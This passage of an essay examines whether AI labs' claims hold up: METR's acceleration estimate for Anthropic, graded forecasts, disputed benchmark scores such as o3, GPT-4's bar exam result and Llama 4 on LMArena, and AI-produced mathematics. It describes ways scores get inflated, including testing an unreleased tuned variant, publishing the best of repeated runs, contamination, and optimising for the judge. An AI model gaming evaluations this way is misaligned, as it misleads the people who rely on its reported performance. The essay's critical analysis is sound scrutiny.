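The estimate relies largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Another is that other labs tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

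METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. By that estimate, if the pace had doubled, it would have reached only about 1.2 times the old rate without the extra help from AI. But nobody ran an experiment in which some of Anthropic's researchers worked without AI, so it is hard to separate AI's contribution from that of more computing power or more staff.

METR's result is much better evidence than OpenAI's September statement that its agents are "meaningfully accelerating" research, because METR specified what it was measuring, what it was comparing it with, and how wrong it might be. The result also makes OpenAI's claim more believable, since OpenAI uses similar agents for similar work.

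Readers can't check most of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and the assessment discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. That is a legitimate reason, but the removal means the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. News coverage dropped some of the remaining detail. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened with the claim that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, but left out that this applied only to well-specified tasks.

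METR's access also showed how much a lab's wording can leave out. In a public report in August, Anthropic described AI's boost to its research as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and considered it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private numbers that one of the main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording is correct for 1.97 but would be equally correct for 1.2, so readers of the public report could not tell which Anthropic meant.

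Anthropic has since started publishing a measure that is closer than agent-workdays to Pachocki's idea of an intern. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of Anthropic's AI research and development is done by AI. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt, with a human supervising. The measure weights tasks by how long people would spend on them, so trivial jobs count for little. But it relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so it would be good for people to check a sample of them.

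### Other forecasts that have come due

Lab leaders have made many other predictions with dates, and some of the deadlines have passed. In April 2024, Elon Musk, who runs the lab xAI, said that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human the next year or within two years. The interview in which Pachocki described the models as "not as smart as people always" came out almost exactly two years later. Musk didn't say how to compare an AI with the smartest human, and AI was already better than nearly everyone at some tasks. But if the models were still sometimes less smart than ordinary people, his forecast failed on any natural reading.

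In January 2025, Altman wrote that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change the output of companies. This prediction is almost impossible to grade, because "might" allows for either outcome and companies' output changes for many reasons. In April 2026, Pachocki said that models were "now capable enough" to materially change the economy, which suggests he thought the big effects were only beginning.

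One forecast did clearly come true. In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* predicted that AI would be able to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. In April 2026, Pachocki reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had supplied some minor but useful ideas for OpenAI's own research. In September, an OpenAI model found the Navier–Stokes proof, a significant discovery that came about two years earlier than OpenAI had forecast.

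| Forecast or target | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | No match for code in general; at best a narrowed match |
| Altman: agents may materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Cannot be judged |
| Amodei: AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | No match |
| Musk: AI is smarter than the smartest human | April 2026 at the latest | No match |
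| OpenAI: automated research intern | September 2026 | Narrowed match |
| OpenAI: AI can make very small discoveries | End of 2026 | Strict match |

One strict match in six is a poor record, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the rate for all labs because these predictions are famous. Predictions often become famous because they were bold or because people argued about them afterwards. A lab that says it will improve a benchmark score by June, and does, gets little coverage.

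The six also differ in purpose. Musk and Amodei were predicting where the technology would go. The research intern was a project that Altman called part of the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research, and OpenAI could move people and computing power to it if it fell behind. Labs will probably do better at meeting targets for their own projects than at forecasting. They also get more chances to adjust the definition of a project's target, because a project needs working descriptions long before it is finished.

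Hedged forecasts are also hard to score. Amodei said only that AI *might* write essentially all code within a year, so he could fairly object to a plain "no match". If he had privately thought the chance was 30%, "might" was the right word, and a single miss would not show he was wrong. If forecasters stated probabilities, we could collect many 30% forecasts and check whether about 30% of them came true.

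### Forecasters who grade themselves

Some AI forecasters do publish a complete record of their predictions. The State of AI Report has made about ten a year since 2018. It never edits them afterwards, and the following year's report grades each one and gives a reason. Of the 69 predictions graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48%, or 57% if partial successes count as half and 59% if they are excluded.

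The report grades the predictions itself and advises readers to treat the partial grades with suspicion. But readers who disagree with a grade can look up the prediction and the reason for the grade, whereas OpenAI's announcement of the research intern gives them less to check.

In an analysis of the predictions made through 2024, which counted partial successes as half, the report scored 75% on industry and 63% on research, but only 38% each on geopolitics and investment. Many of the misses were wrong only about timing. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, which happened after the year had passed.

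In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress. In February 2026, it compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened by the end of that year. Where it could measure progress, it estimated the pace at roughly 65% of the scenario's.

The 65% measures speed, not the share of predictions that came true. If the scenario had AI reaching some level after ten months, at 65% of the speed AI would reach it after a little more than fifteen, and anyone grading the prediction at ten months would have to call it a miss. A scenario in which everything happened as described, but at 65% of the speed, would score 65% by this measure and 0% by the State of AI Report's. The first number is more useful for judging how fast AI is moving, and the second for betting on a date.

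One of the lowest grades was for how much AI speeds up AI research. The authors explained, in reply to readers, that their estimate for early 2025 had been too high. They had written the scenario before METR published a study in which AI made software developers slower. By their revised estimate, the speedup in late 2025 was about what they had originally believed it was in early 2025. They thought the grade was arguably too harsh, since the speedup had grown a good deal over the year. A prediction can therefore fail when its starting point is corrected, even if the trend doesn't change.

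Readers also disputed some of the grades for predictions without numbers. The scenario described models that their developers update "frequently". One reader took this to mean every day or week, and thought the authors had graded the prediction too generously. The authors replied that they hadn't predicted updates that frequent until early 2027. People have a similar but much larger dispute with OpenAI over the word "intern".

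No one has published how often labs reach their targets, and there are several reasons not to use 48% or 65% as an estimate.

- *Control.* The State of AI Report can't make a merger happen in order to be right about it. A lab can put more researchers on a target, lower the pass mark, or announce success when the work is nearly done.
- *Selection.* The report grades every prediction it makes. A lab can set twenty targets internally and tell the public about the three that are going well, or quietly stop mentioning a public target that isn't.
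- *Difficulty.* The report deliberately picks events that would be somewhat surprising. Labs' targets range from the almost certain to the fanciful.
- *Incentives.* A lab may announce an ambitious date to attract investors or employees, and a missed date may cost it little. A forecaster whose reputation depends on accuracy has more to lose.

Some of these would raise the labs' apparent success rate and others would lower it, so we can't say whether to expect the labs' rate to be above or below 48%. The research predictions, at 63%, are closer in subject to what labs announce, but there are only 16 of them. Labs could usefully copy both groups' practice of returning to each prediction on a fixed date, including the ones that went badly, and putting the original wording next to the result.

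## Do announced test scores hold up when outsiders repeat the test?

Outsiders can often check a test score by running the test again, whereas they can't easily check whether OpenAI has an automated research intern. In the best-known disputes over scores, the scores mostly held up, but the broader claims that labs or their readers had based on them did not.

### Human parity in translation

In March 2018, Microsoft announced that its researchers believed they had built the first system to translate sentences in news articles from Chinese to English as well as a person (Microsoft, 2018). *Neural Machine Translation reaches historic milestone* (Microsoft, 2018), a post on the company's product blog, did not limit its opening claim to sentences or news, and described a system with "the same accuracy as a human".

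Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) were more careful in their own paper, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, which defined human parity statistically. A system achieves it on a test set if people's quality scores for its translations don't differ significantly from their scores for human translations. They added that parity on one test set wouldn't automatically extend to other languages or kinds of text.

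To apply the definition, Microsoft hired bilingual crowd workers to rate the accuracy of translations from 0 to 100. They saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time. The best system averaged 69.0 and the professional translators 68.5. The difference wasn't significant, and further rounds on other samples of sentences gave the same result. Microsoft therefore met its definition, which it published together with the result.

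Under a definition like this, a lab can reach parity either because its translations are as good as human ones or because it collected too few ratings to detect a difference. If raters prefer the human translation 55% of the time, the difference isn't significant after 100 comparisons but is very clear after 1,000. Microsoft collected at least 1,827 ratings per system, so a small sample wasn't its main problem.

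The test sentences were a bigger problem, because about half of the 2,001 had originally been written in English. They were translated into Chinese for the test, and Microsoft's system then translated them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) had five people rank the translations again. They ranked the human translation significantly higher for sentences originally written in Chinese, and the machine translation slightly higher for the rest.

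Toral and colleagues also reanalysed the ratings from Microsoft's crowd workers, using only the half of the sentences originally written in Chinese. The human translation again scored significantly higher. They used a different statistical model from Microsoft's, so this wasn't an exact repeat of the original test on half the data. But it suggests that Microsoft might not have met its own definition of human parity if it had tested only text originally written in Chinese, such as Chinese newspaper articles.

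The crowd workers also saw each sentence by itself. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk asked professional translators to choose the more accurate of two translations, either of single sentences or of whole articles.

| What the translators saw | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
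| Whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |

The difference between the human and machine translations wasn't significant for single sentences, which agrees with Microsoft's result, but raters significantly preferred the human translation when they saw whole articles. In one article, the human translator consistently called an app "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees one of these sentences alone may not notice anything wrong, but a reader of the whole article would wonder whether the names referred to the same app.

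The raters' expertise mattered too. In the rankings collected by Toral and colleagues, two professional translators saw a much larger gap between human and machine translations than three bilingual language researchers did, and agreed with each other more often.

The most complete reassessment is by Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*. One of them checked translations of 150 sentences for errors without knowing who or what had produced them. The machine made at least one error in 118 sentences, Microsoft's human translators in 81, and a second set of professional translators, whose work had been heavily edited to sound fluent, in 103. Raters who read whole articles had no significant preference between the machine and this second set on accuracy, though they found the human version much more fluent.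 Whether a machine matches professional translators therefore depends partly on which translators it is compared with.

These experiments used only a few raters each, but a larger evaluation gave a similar result. In 2018, an English-to-Czech translation system outscored human translators at WMT, the field's annual evaluation. Läubli and colleagues report that when the organisers switched to texts originally written in English and let raters see the whole document in 2019, human translation was significantly better than the same system.

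Microsoft used the field's standard methods and released its data, which is how others found the problems. Those problems don't mean that it faked or miscalculated anything. Läubli and colleagues wrote in 2018 that their different result didn't imply an error on either side. The methods had been good enough for comparing mediocre systems with each other, but not for evaluating a system close to human quality.

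Machines have since done well under the stricter conditions. For 2025, WMT used original texts, whole documents and professional annotators. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that the human translation was in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, compiled expert error counts from earlier years. The human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of three in 2024. The exception in those first two years was Chinese to English, the pair in Microsoft's announcement, where the human translation ranked twelfth of 16 in 2023.

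Some of these human translations were poor, so outscoring them doesn't show that machines beat the best translators. But machine translation is now clearly better than many of the human translations that people pay for. Microsoft's headline was wrong about news articles in 2018, but would have been reasonable perhaps five or six years later.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model scored "around the top 10% of test-takers" on a simulated version of the bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers (Tech Brew, 2024). According to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*, a separate group of researchers gave GPT-4 a score of 297, above the 273 required in Arizona, which has a high passing score.

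A percentile depends on the comparison group as well as the score. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that GPT-4 placed near the 90th percentile when compared with people who took the February exam in Illinois. Many of them had failed in July and were retaking it, and repeat test-takers score much lower than test-takers in general. Martínez also estimated GPT-4's percentile in other groups.

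| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois | Near the 90th percentile | Not given |
| July test-takers | Below the 69th | About the 48th |
| First-time test-takers | About the 62nd | About the 42nd |
| People who passed | About the 48th | About the 15th |

The last row, from the same paper, compares GPT-4 with people who had qualified as lawyers or were about to, which is probably the closest to what a client would want to know. Martínez therefore had a strong case that "top 10%" was misleading, although VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first scored the exam rejected that conclusion.

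The essay scores are less certain than the table suggests. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) recounts the criticism that the original researchers didn't use the standard grading rubrics of real bar exams and presented only GPT-4's best performances. However, Martínez confirmed a score of 75.66% on the multiple-choice part, which counts for half of the total.

GPT-4 almost certainly did well enough to pass the bar exam, which was what most people cared about, but the choice of comparison group inflated its percentile by more than 20 points. Passing the bar stopped being a milestone for general models long ago, though researchers still use the exam's multiple-choice questions. *Thomson* (2026), on a family of models for legal and other professional work, includes 608 of them among its tests.

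### The o3 that OpenAI announced and the o3 that it released

ARC Prize published its analysis of a "breakthrough high score" by OpenAI's o3 model on December 20, 2024. Its analysis of the released o3, published on April 22, 2025, reported very different scores.

The test was ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the player sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another and has to work out the rule. In December, a preview of o3 scored 75.7% on tasks that ARC Prize had kept off the internet. With about 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5%. In April, the released version of o3 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, so many attempts returned no answer that ARC Prize could not report a full result.

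Extra computing helps because a system can attempt a puzzle many times and then choose among its answers. In December, o3 made six attempts per puzzle in the cheaper run and 1,024 in the expensive one. Suppose a system finds the right answer to a puzzle in 30% of its attempts and spreads its mistakes over many different wrong answers. A single attempt will probably fail, but the right answer will almost certainly be the most common among 1,024 attempts, so a system that submits its most common answer will succeed.

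The model had also changed. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was different from the one tested in December, used less computing, and had been adapted for chat and other product uses. OpenAI had trained the December version on most of the benchmark's public practice puzzles. ARC Prize publishes those puzzles for that purpose and scores models on different ones, but the practice may well have helped.

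Scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, show a similar gap. In December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, when no other model had solved more than 2%. In April, Epoch AI ran its own test of the released version and got about 10%.

Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computing power or a different set of problems. OpenAI's result came from 180 problems and Epoch AI's from 290, but that change can explain only part of the difference. If the larger set included all of the smaller one and o3 had failed every added problem, its score would have fallen from 25% to about 16%. The rest of the difference presumably came from the model, the harness and the computing power.

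In fairness to OpenAI, it had said that its 25% came from aggressive settings, and its December chart also showed a lower score close to what Epoch AI found. But OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath's creation and had access to most of the problems, which few people knew until after the announcement. There is no good evidence that it trained o3 on them, though the arrangement made it harder for outsiders to rule this out. OpenAI could have avoided the suspicion by disclosing the arrangement earlier.

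These scores are now mostly of historical interest. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored about 90% on ARC-AGI-1 for roughly $12 per puzzle, while the expensive o3 run had cost an estimated $4,500 per puzzle. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, whose problems are harder than any o3 was tested on in 2024. The o3 announcement was therefore a good guide to what AI would soon be able to do, though not to what customers would get four months later.

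### Llama 4's place on the leaderboard

On LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots, people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised that one of them, Maverick, had a rating of 1417, which put the model in second place. But Meta had entered an "experimental chat version", which it had optimised for conversation and didn't release. The public version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it a few days later.

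Meta mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, so a careful reader could have noticed it. LMArena replied that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and had not interpreted LMArena's rules the way it expected model providers to. LMArena then updated the rules.

The version on the leaderboard wrote long, cheerful answers with many emojis. Voters evidently liked them, so the score of 1417 did reflect their preferences, but for a version that people couldn't download. A developer who chose Maverick for its rank would have got a quite different model.

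Meta also had many chances to find a version that did well. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before the release. If all 27 were equally good and each rating had a random error of about 10 points, the top-rated variant would, by luck, appear about 20 points better than it is on average. This is much too small to explain a fall of 30 places, but it could change the order of two models at the top.

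Some people also suspected that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the questions in other benchmarks. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI group, denied it. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

Optimising for the judge is also a problem outside chatbots. In the 2025 translation evaluation, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in all but one language pair when software scored the translations, but Kocmi and colleagues report that it did considerably worse than the top systems when people judged them.

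### How often do two testers disagree?

We can't tell from famous disputes how often announced scores fail to hold up. The largest systematic comparison so far, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), collected 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

The paper's main finding is that hardly anyone repeats a test. Of 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party. Of the roughly 900 with results from more than one, 7.2% showed a difference above 5%. But of the 181 cases where more than one organisation reported the same kind of score, 94 (52%) differed by more than 5%. The 52% figure seems more useful for judging a published score, since many of the 900 combinations presumably don't contain two directly comparable scores.

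The 52% covers disagreements between any organisations, not only between a lab and an outsider, and it includes labs' scores that were too low as well as too high. Some of the disagreement is due to chance, and testers may be more likely to repeat a result that looks suspicious. The figure therefore doesn't show that half of labs' scores are false.

Chance affects scores more on some benchmarks than on others. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes 23 runs of the same setup on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks that require an AI to use software tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. In each run, the AI took different actions and the AI judge wrote new grading criteria.

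With that much variation, two honest testers using the same model and harness would get scores more than five points apart about half the time. This is close to the 52% in the larger comparison, where the threshold didn't allow for chance. Most benchmarks are probably less noisy than LiveMCPBench, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the disagreements, but it could explain many.

A lab could also report a score more than seven points above its own average by running this benchmark 23 times and publishing only the best result, without changing the model or writing anything false.

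Small choices in the testing software can also change a score. If a model ends its answer with "B, although C is tempting", one program might record B and another C. *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure* (2026) recommends calculating how far a score could move under different rules for extracting the answer. Labs have little reason not to do this, since it requires no new runs of the model.

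Outsiders often can't tell which of these causes is responsible, because labs leave out the necessary details. Reuel and colleagues looked at 180 combinations that both the developer and an outsider had reported, and checked for basic settings needed to repeat a test, such as the limit on answer length. On average, outsiders had supplied 16.6% of these settings and developers 0.0%. Tests of agents, which can depend heavily on the harness, were also among those most often reported only by the developer.

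We therefore don't have a good estimate of how much labs' scores fall on average when someone else runs the test. The few hundred existing comparisons mix different models, settings and kinds of tester. A fair study would choose announced scores at random and rerun each test several times under the lab's stated conditions, to check whether labs report their results accurately. It would then rerun the tests with the public model and a standard harness, to check whether customers can expect the same performance.

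### Accurate scores that mislead

These two comparisons can give very different verdicts on the same announcement.

| Announcement | As a result for what the lab tested | As many people understood it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: human parity in translation | Narrowed match, since the definition came with the result | No match in 2018 for whole news articles |
| OpenAI: GPT-4 does well enough to pass the bar | Probably a strict match | Probably a strict match |
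| OpenAI: GPT-4 is in the top 10% | Narrowed match, for February test-takers | No match for July or first-time test-takers |
| OpenAI: o3 scores 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 | Strict match, on ARC Prize's hidden tasks | No match for the released model |
| OpenAI: o3 solves 25% of FrontierMath | Cannot be judged, since no outsider repeated that run | No match for the released model |
| Meta: Llama 4 Maverick is second on LMArena | Strict match for the experimental version | No match for the public version |

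No announcement clearly fails the comparison in the middle column, but most clearly fail the one in the last column. People who defend the labs tend to be thinking of the first comparison, and their critics of the second.

The results in the last column are not a failure rate for announced scores, because these are cases that people disputed. Some repeat tests agreed closely with the announced results. Martínez confirmed GPT-4's multiple-choice score, and Läubli's translators had no significant preference between human and machine translations of single sentences, as Microsoft had found.

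False statements seem to be rare compared with omissions. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), an audit of papers that introduced benchmarks, found that the papers often left out important details but found none that misstated them. The papers' authors had less money at stake than a lab launching a product does, but most of the cases above fit the same pattern.

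Omitting a fact can mislead readers as badly as publishing a false number. One way to judge an omission is by whether the lab knew, when it made the announcement, that a typical reader would draw the wrong conclusion. Microsoft gave its definition, limits and data, and its broader headlines look more like enthusiasm than deceit. OpenAI mentioned the heavy computing behind o3, and it would have been hard to say in December exactly how the released model would differ. Meta's case is worse, because the public version of Llama 4 already existed when Meta advertised the score of a different version, so Meta very likely knew that readers would be misled.

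Contamination, where a model has seen the test questions or their answers in training, is harder to classify because the lab may not know about it. The researchers who scored GPT-4's bar exam believed the questions weren't in its training data, but *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* notes that nobody outside OpenAI can verify this.

A model can also become familiar with a test without seeing the exact questions. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) warn of new forms of contamination on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Models receive these puzzles as grids of numbers that stand for colours. Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right colours in its reasoning even though the prompt hadn't mentioned them. It had evidently learned a lot about ARC-AGI puzzles in training, which could help it on new ones.

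### ARC Prize Verified

ARC Prize had tested selected models on hidden tasks from the beginning, but companies also announced ARC-AGI scores they had calculated themselves, sometimes to raise money. In November 2025, ARC Prize responded with a programme called ARC Prize Verified, which counts a score as verified only if it comes from ARC Prize's own hidden tests. ARC Prize publishes the testing procedure, and models that go through it get a badge and a place on the official leaderboard.

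ARC Prize also recruited an academic panel to audit the procedure. The first members were Todd Gureckis of New York University, Guy Van den Broeck of UCLA, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Vishal Misra of Columbia. Their job is to check that the testing is fair and consistent. They don't have to approve every score or decide whether a model is an AGI. Unlike the expert panel in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, this panel had named members and a stated job from the start.

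Hidden tests make it much harder to train on the answers, but they can leak. For ARC-AGI-2, the successor to the puzzles that o3 took, ARC Prize has two hidden sets of 120 tasks each: a fully private set for its competition and a "semi-private" one for other scores. To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send the tasks to the company's servers, and Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that this carries some risk. A company would have to break its promises to exploit this access, but it could also keep the tasks by accident.

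Publishing the test conditions helps readers account for the harness and the computing behind a score. For example, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 at a cost of $0.81 per task. With a harness from Poetiq that has the model repeatedly check and improve its answers, ARC Prize verified a score of 54% at $31 per task. ARC Prize lists such systems in a separate category, so readers can see that the additional 23 points made each task about 38 times as expensive. Quoting only the verified 54% would leave out that increase in cost, which is the most important fact about the score.

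The programme does less about differences between the tested and released versions of a model. ARC Prize also used hidden tasks to test o3 in December 2024, and the score was correct for the preview. A badge would have made that score more credible, but it wouldn't have shown how the released model would perform. Verification also doesn't produce a single score when the harness affects the result, as with GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3.

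The sponsors are another possible weakness. Five AI labs announced donations to help pay for ARC-AGI-3 at the same time as the programme was announced. ARC Prize states that donations don't affect testing or scores, and that all the donors accepted its standard policy. A lab would probably object if ARC Prize favoured a competitor, and it could complain to the panel. It is less clear who would object to a decision that suited all five labs, such as a more generous harness for every model.

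## Do announced mathematical and scientific results hold up?

Outsiders can check a published proof without access to the model, its harness or a hidden test, and the proof's validity doesn't depend on how many attempts the model needed. Announcements about mathematics should therefore hold up better than announcements about test scores, and since mid-2026 they mostly have. But a proof shows only that a statement is true, and labs usually also claim that a result is new or important. Those claims have held up much less well, especially in laboratory science and engineering.

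### Ten problems that somebody had already solved

Thomas Bloom runs a website that labels more than a thousand problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős as open or solved. In October 2025, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then posted that the model had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems and made progress on another 11. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim, according to The Decoder.

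GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers. Fortune (2025) reported that Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. Weil deleted the post.

Sellke's and Weil's wordings differ by only a few words, but only Sellke's was accurate. GPT-5's work was still useful, because Bloom hadn't known about those papers. Rediscoveries of this kind were already common on his site. Quanta Magazine (2026) counts 111 problems that went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and notes that some had been solved years earlier.

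OpenAI was more careful in May 2026, when it announced that a model had disproved something mathematicians had believed for nearly 80 years. It published supporting remarks from several mathematicians alongside the result (*OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem*, 2026). One of them was Bloom, whose support was good evidence because he had sharply criticised the earlier claim.

### First Proof

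In February 2026, a group of leading mathematicians published ten research problems under the name First Proof. They had already solved the problems but held back the solutions for a week so an AI couldn't look them up.

OpenAI posted attempts at all ten First Proof problems and at first believed that six were probably correct. After reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, it decided that its proof for problem 2 was wrong, leaving five it still thought were probably correct (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) also puts OpenAI's total at about five after expert review, and credits Google DeepMind's research agent, Aletheia, with six solutions that a majority of assessors accepted.

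OpenAI had never said it was certain. If each of six proofs has an 85% chance of being correct, about five should turn out to be correct, so this is a good result for a suitably hedged claim.

It is harder to say how much the model did by itself. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that it retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems chose the best of several attempts. OpenAI disclosed all this and admitted that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation. The organisers hadn't set rules for taking part and didn't grade the answers. Between March and June, they tested and graded four systems themselves on a second set of problems.

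Holding back the solutions didn't entirely prevent the kind of mistake Weil had made. Scientific American reports that in the organisers' own tests, AI models wrote confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct. One of those two, for problem 9, turned out to be nearly identical to an existing proof.

### What happened to 700 answers

Labs usually announce their successes and say little about failed attempts. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) is much more informative. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open, and the paper reports how many answers passed each stage of checking.

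| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checker considered possibly correct | 212 | 30% |
| Answers that mathematicians could mark right or wrong | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct answers | 63 | 9% |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Answers with a solution that appeared to be new | 4 | 0.6% |

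The mathematicians found fundamental flaws in 137 of the 200 answers they could grade. Aletheia's checker had passed every one of them.

Another 50 answers were correct but didn't solve the intended problem. Suppose a problem asks for whole numbers that satisfy *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³. The author surely means positive numbers, but 0, 1 and 1 also fit the equation. Many of Aletheia's answers relied on gaps like this, often because it hadn't been given the definitions Bloom's site used. In one case, the site had copied the problem correctly, and the flaw was in Erdős's own wording.

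Of the 13 answers to the intended question, five pointed to a solution in the literature, and four were solutions that Aletheia worked out but someone else had already found. The remaining four seemed new, though two of them solved just one part of a problem. The team had once counted nine new solutions, but the number fell as experts recognised earlier work, and fell again after the paper became public. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had answered one problem, apparently without its authors noticing. Another problem was nearly the same as a question from a 2012 contest to select China's Olympiad team.

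The team found it harder to show that a solution was new than to show that it was correct. They also judged none of the four new solutions significant enough for its own research paper.

Even figures this complete are easy to misread. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that 13 out of 700 isn't a rate of successful proofs, because the 13 include solutions that Aletheia only looked up, and some of the 700 problems weren't open. Nobody graded the 488 answers that Aletheia's checker rejected, so a few of those may have been right.

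A model's answer becomes an announcement only when the lab presents it to the public as a result, so it would also be wrong to conclude that 98% of DeepMind's claims were false. If DeepMind had announced all 212 answers that its checker passed, about 6% would have been correct answers to the intended question. If it had announced the 63 technically correct ones, the figure would have been 21%. It announced 13 and described which of them were new. The same model can therefore have a poor record or a good one, depending on how carefully the lab filters its output.

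The figures are a year old, and current models would do far better.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Experts take a long time to check proofs by hand, and they don't always agree. Five mathematicians graded one of Aletheia's answers and never settled whether a step that four of them accepted was rigorous enough.

A proof assistant such as Lean avoids this problem. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks that each step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. An author who can't yet prove a step can write "sorry" in its place, and Lean will flag it. If Lean accepts a complete proof, there is no room for dispute about its rigour, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

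People still have to read the statement of the theorem. Lean would accept 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and Feng and colleagues stress that formal checking can't show whether a problem means what its author intended or whether somebody solved it long ago. But reading a statement is usually much easier than reading a proof. In October 2026, OpenAI published a 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed. The formal statement of its theorem takes up nine lines and uses the definition from Lean's standard library, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). A mathematician who trusts Lean needs to check only those nine lines.

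Proofs can now be checked very quickly. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, on October 18 and formalized the proof in Lean the next day. The conjecture implies two other central conjectures, including the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. OpenAI published both versions of the proof on October 26 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The conjecture dates from 1991, so OpenAI could not have adjusted the criterion after seeing the result, and the announcement is a clear strict match.

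Other results are easy to check for different reasons. Fortune (2026) reports that an AI resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939, in July, and that others had verified the result by the next morning. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* also mentions a new Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their columns. An ordinary computer can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows in moments.

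### Hundreds of papers in one day

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. It didn't have complete formal proofs for most of them, so the release is a useful test of how well announced results hold up without such proofs.

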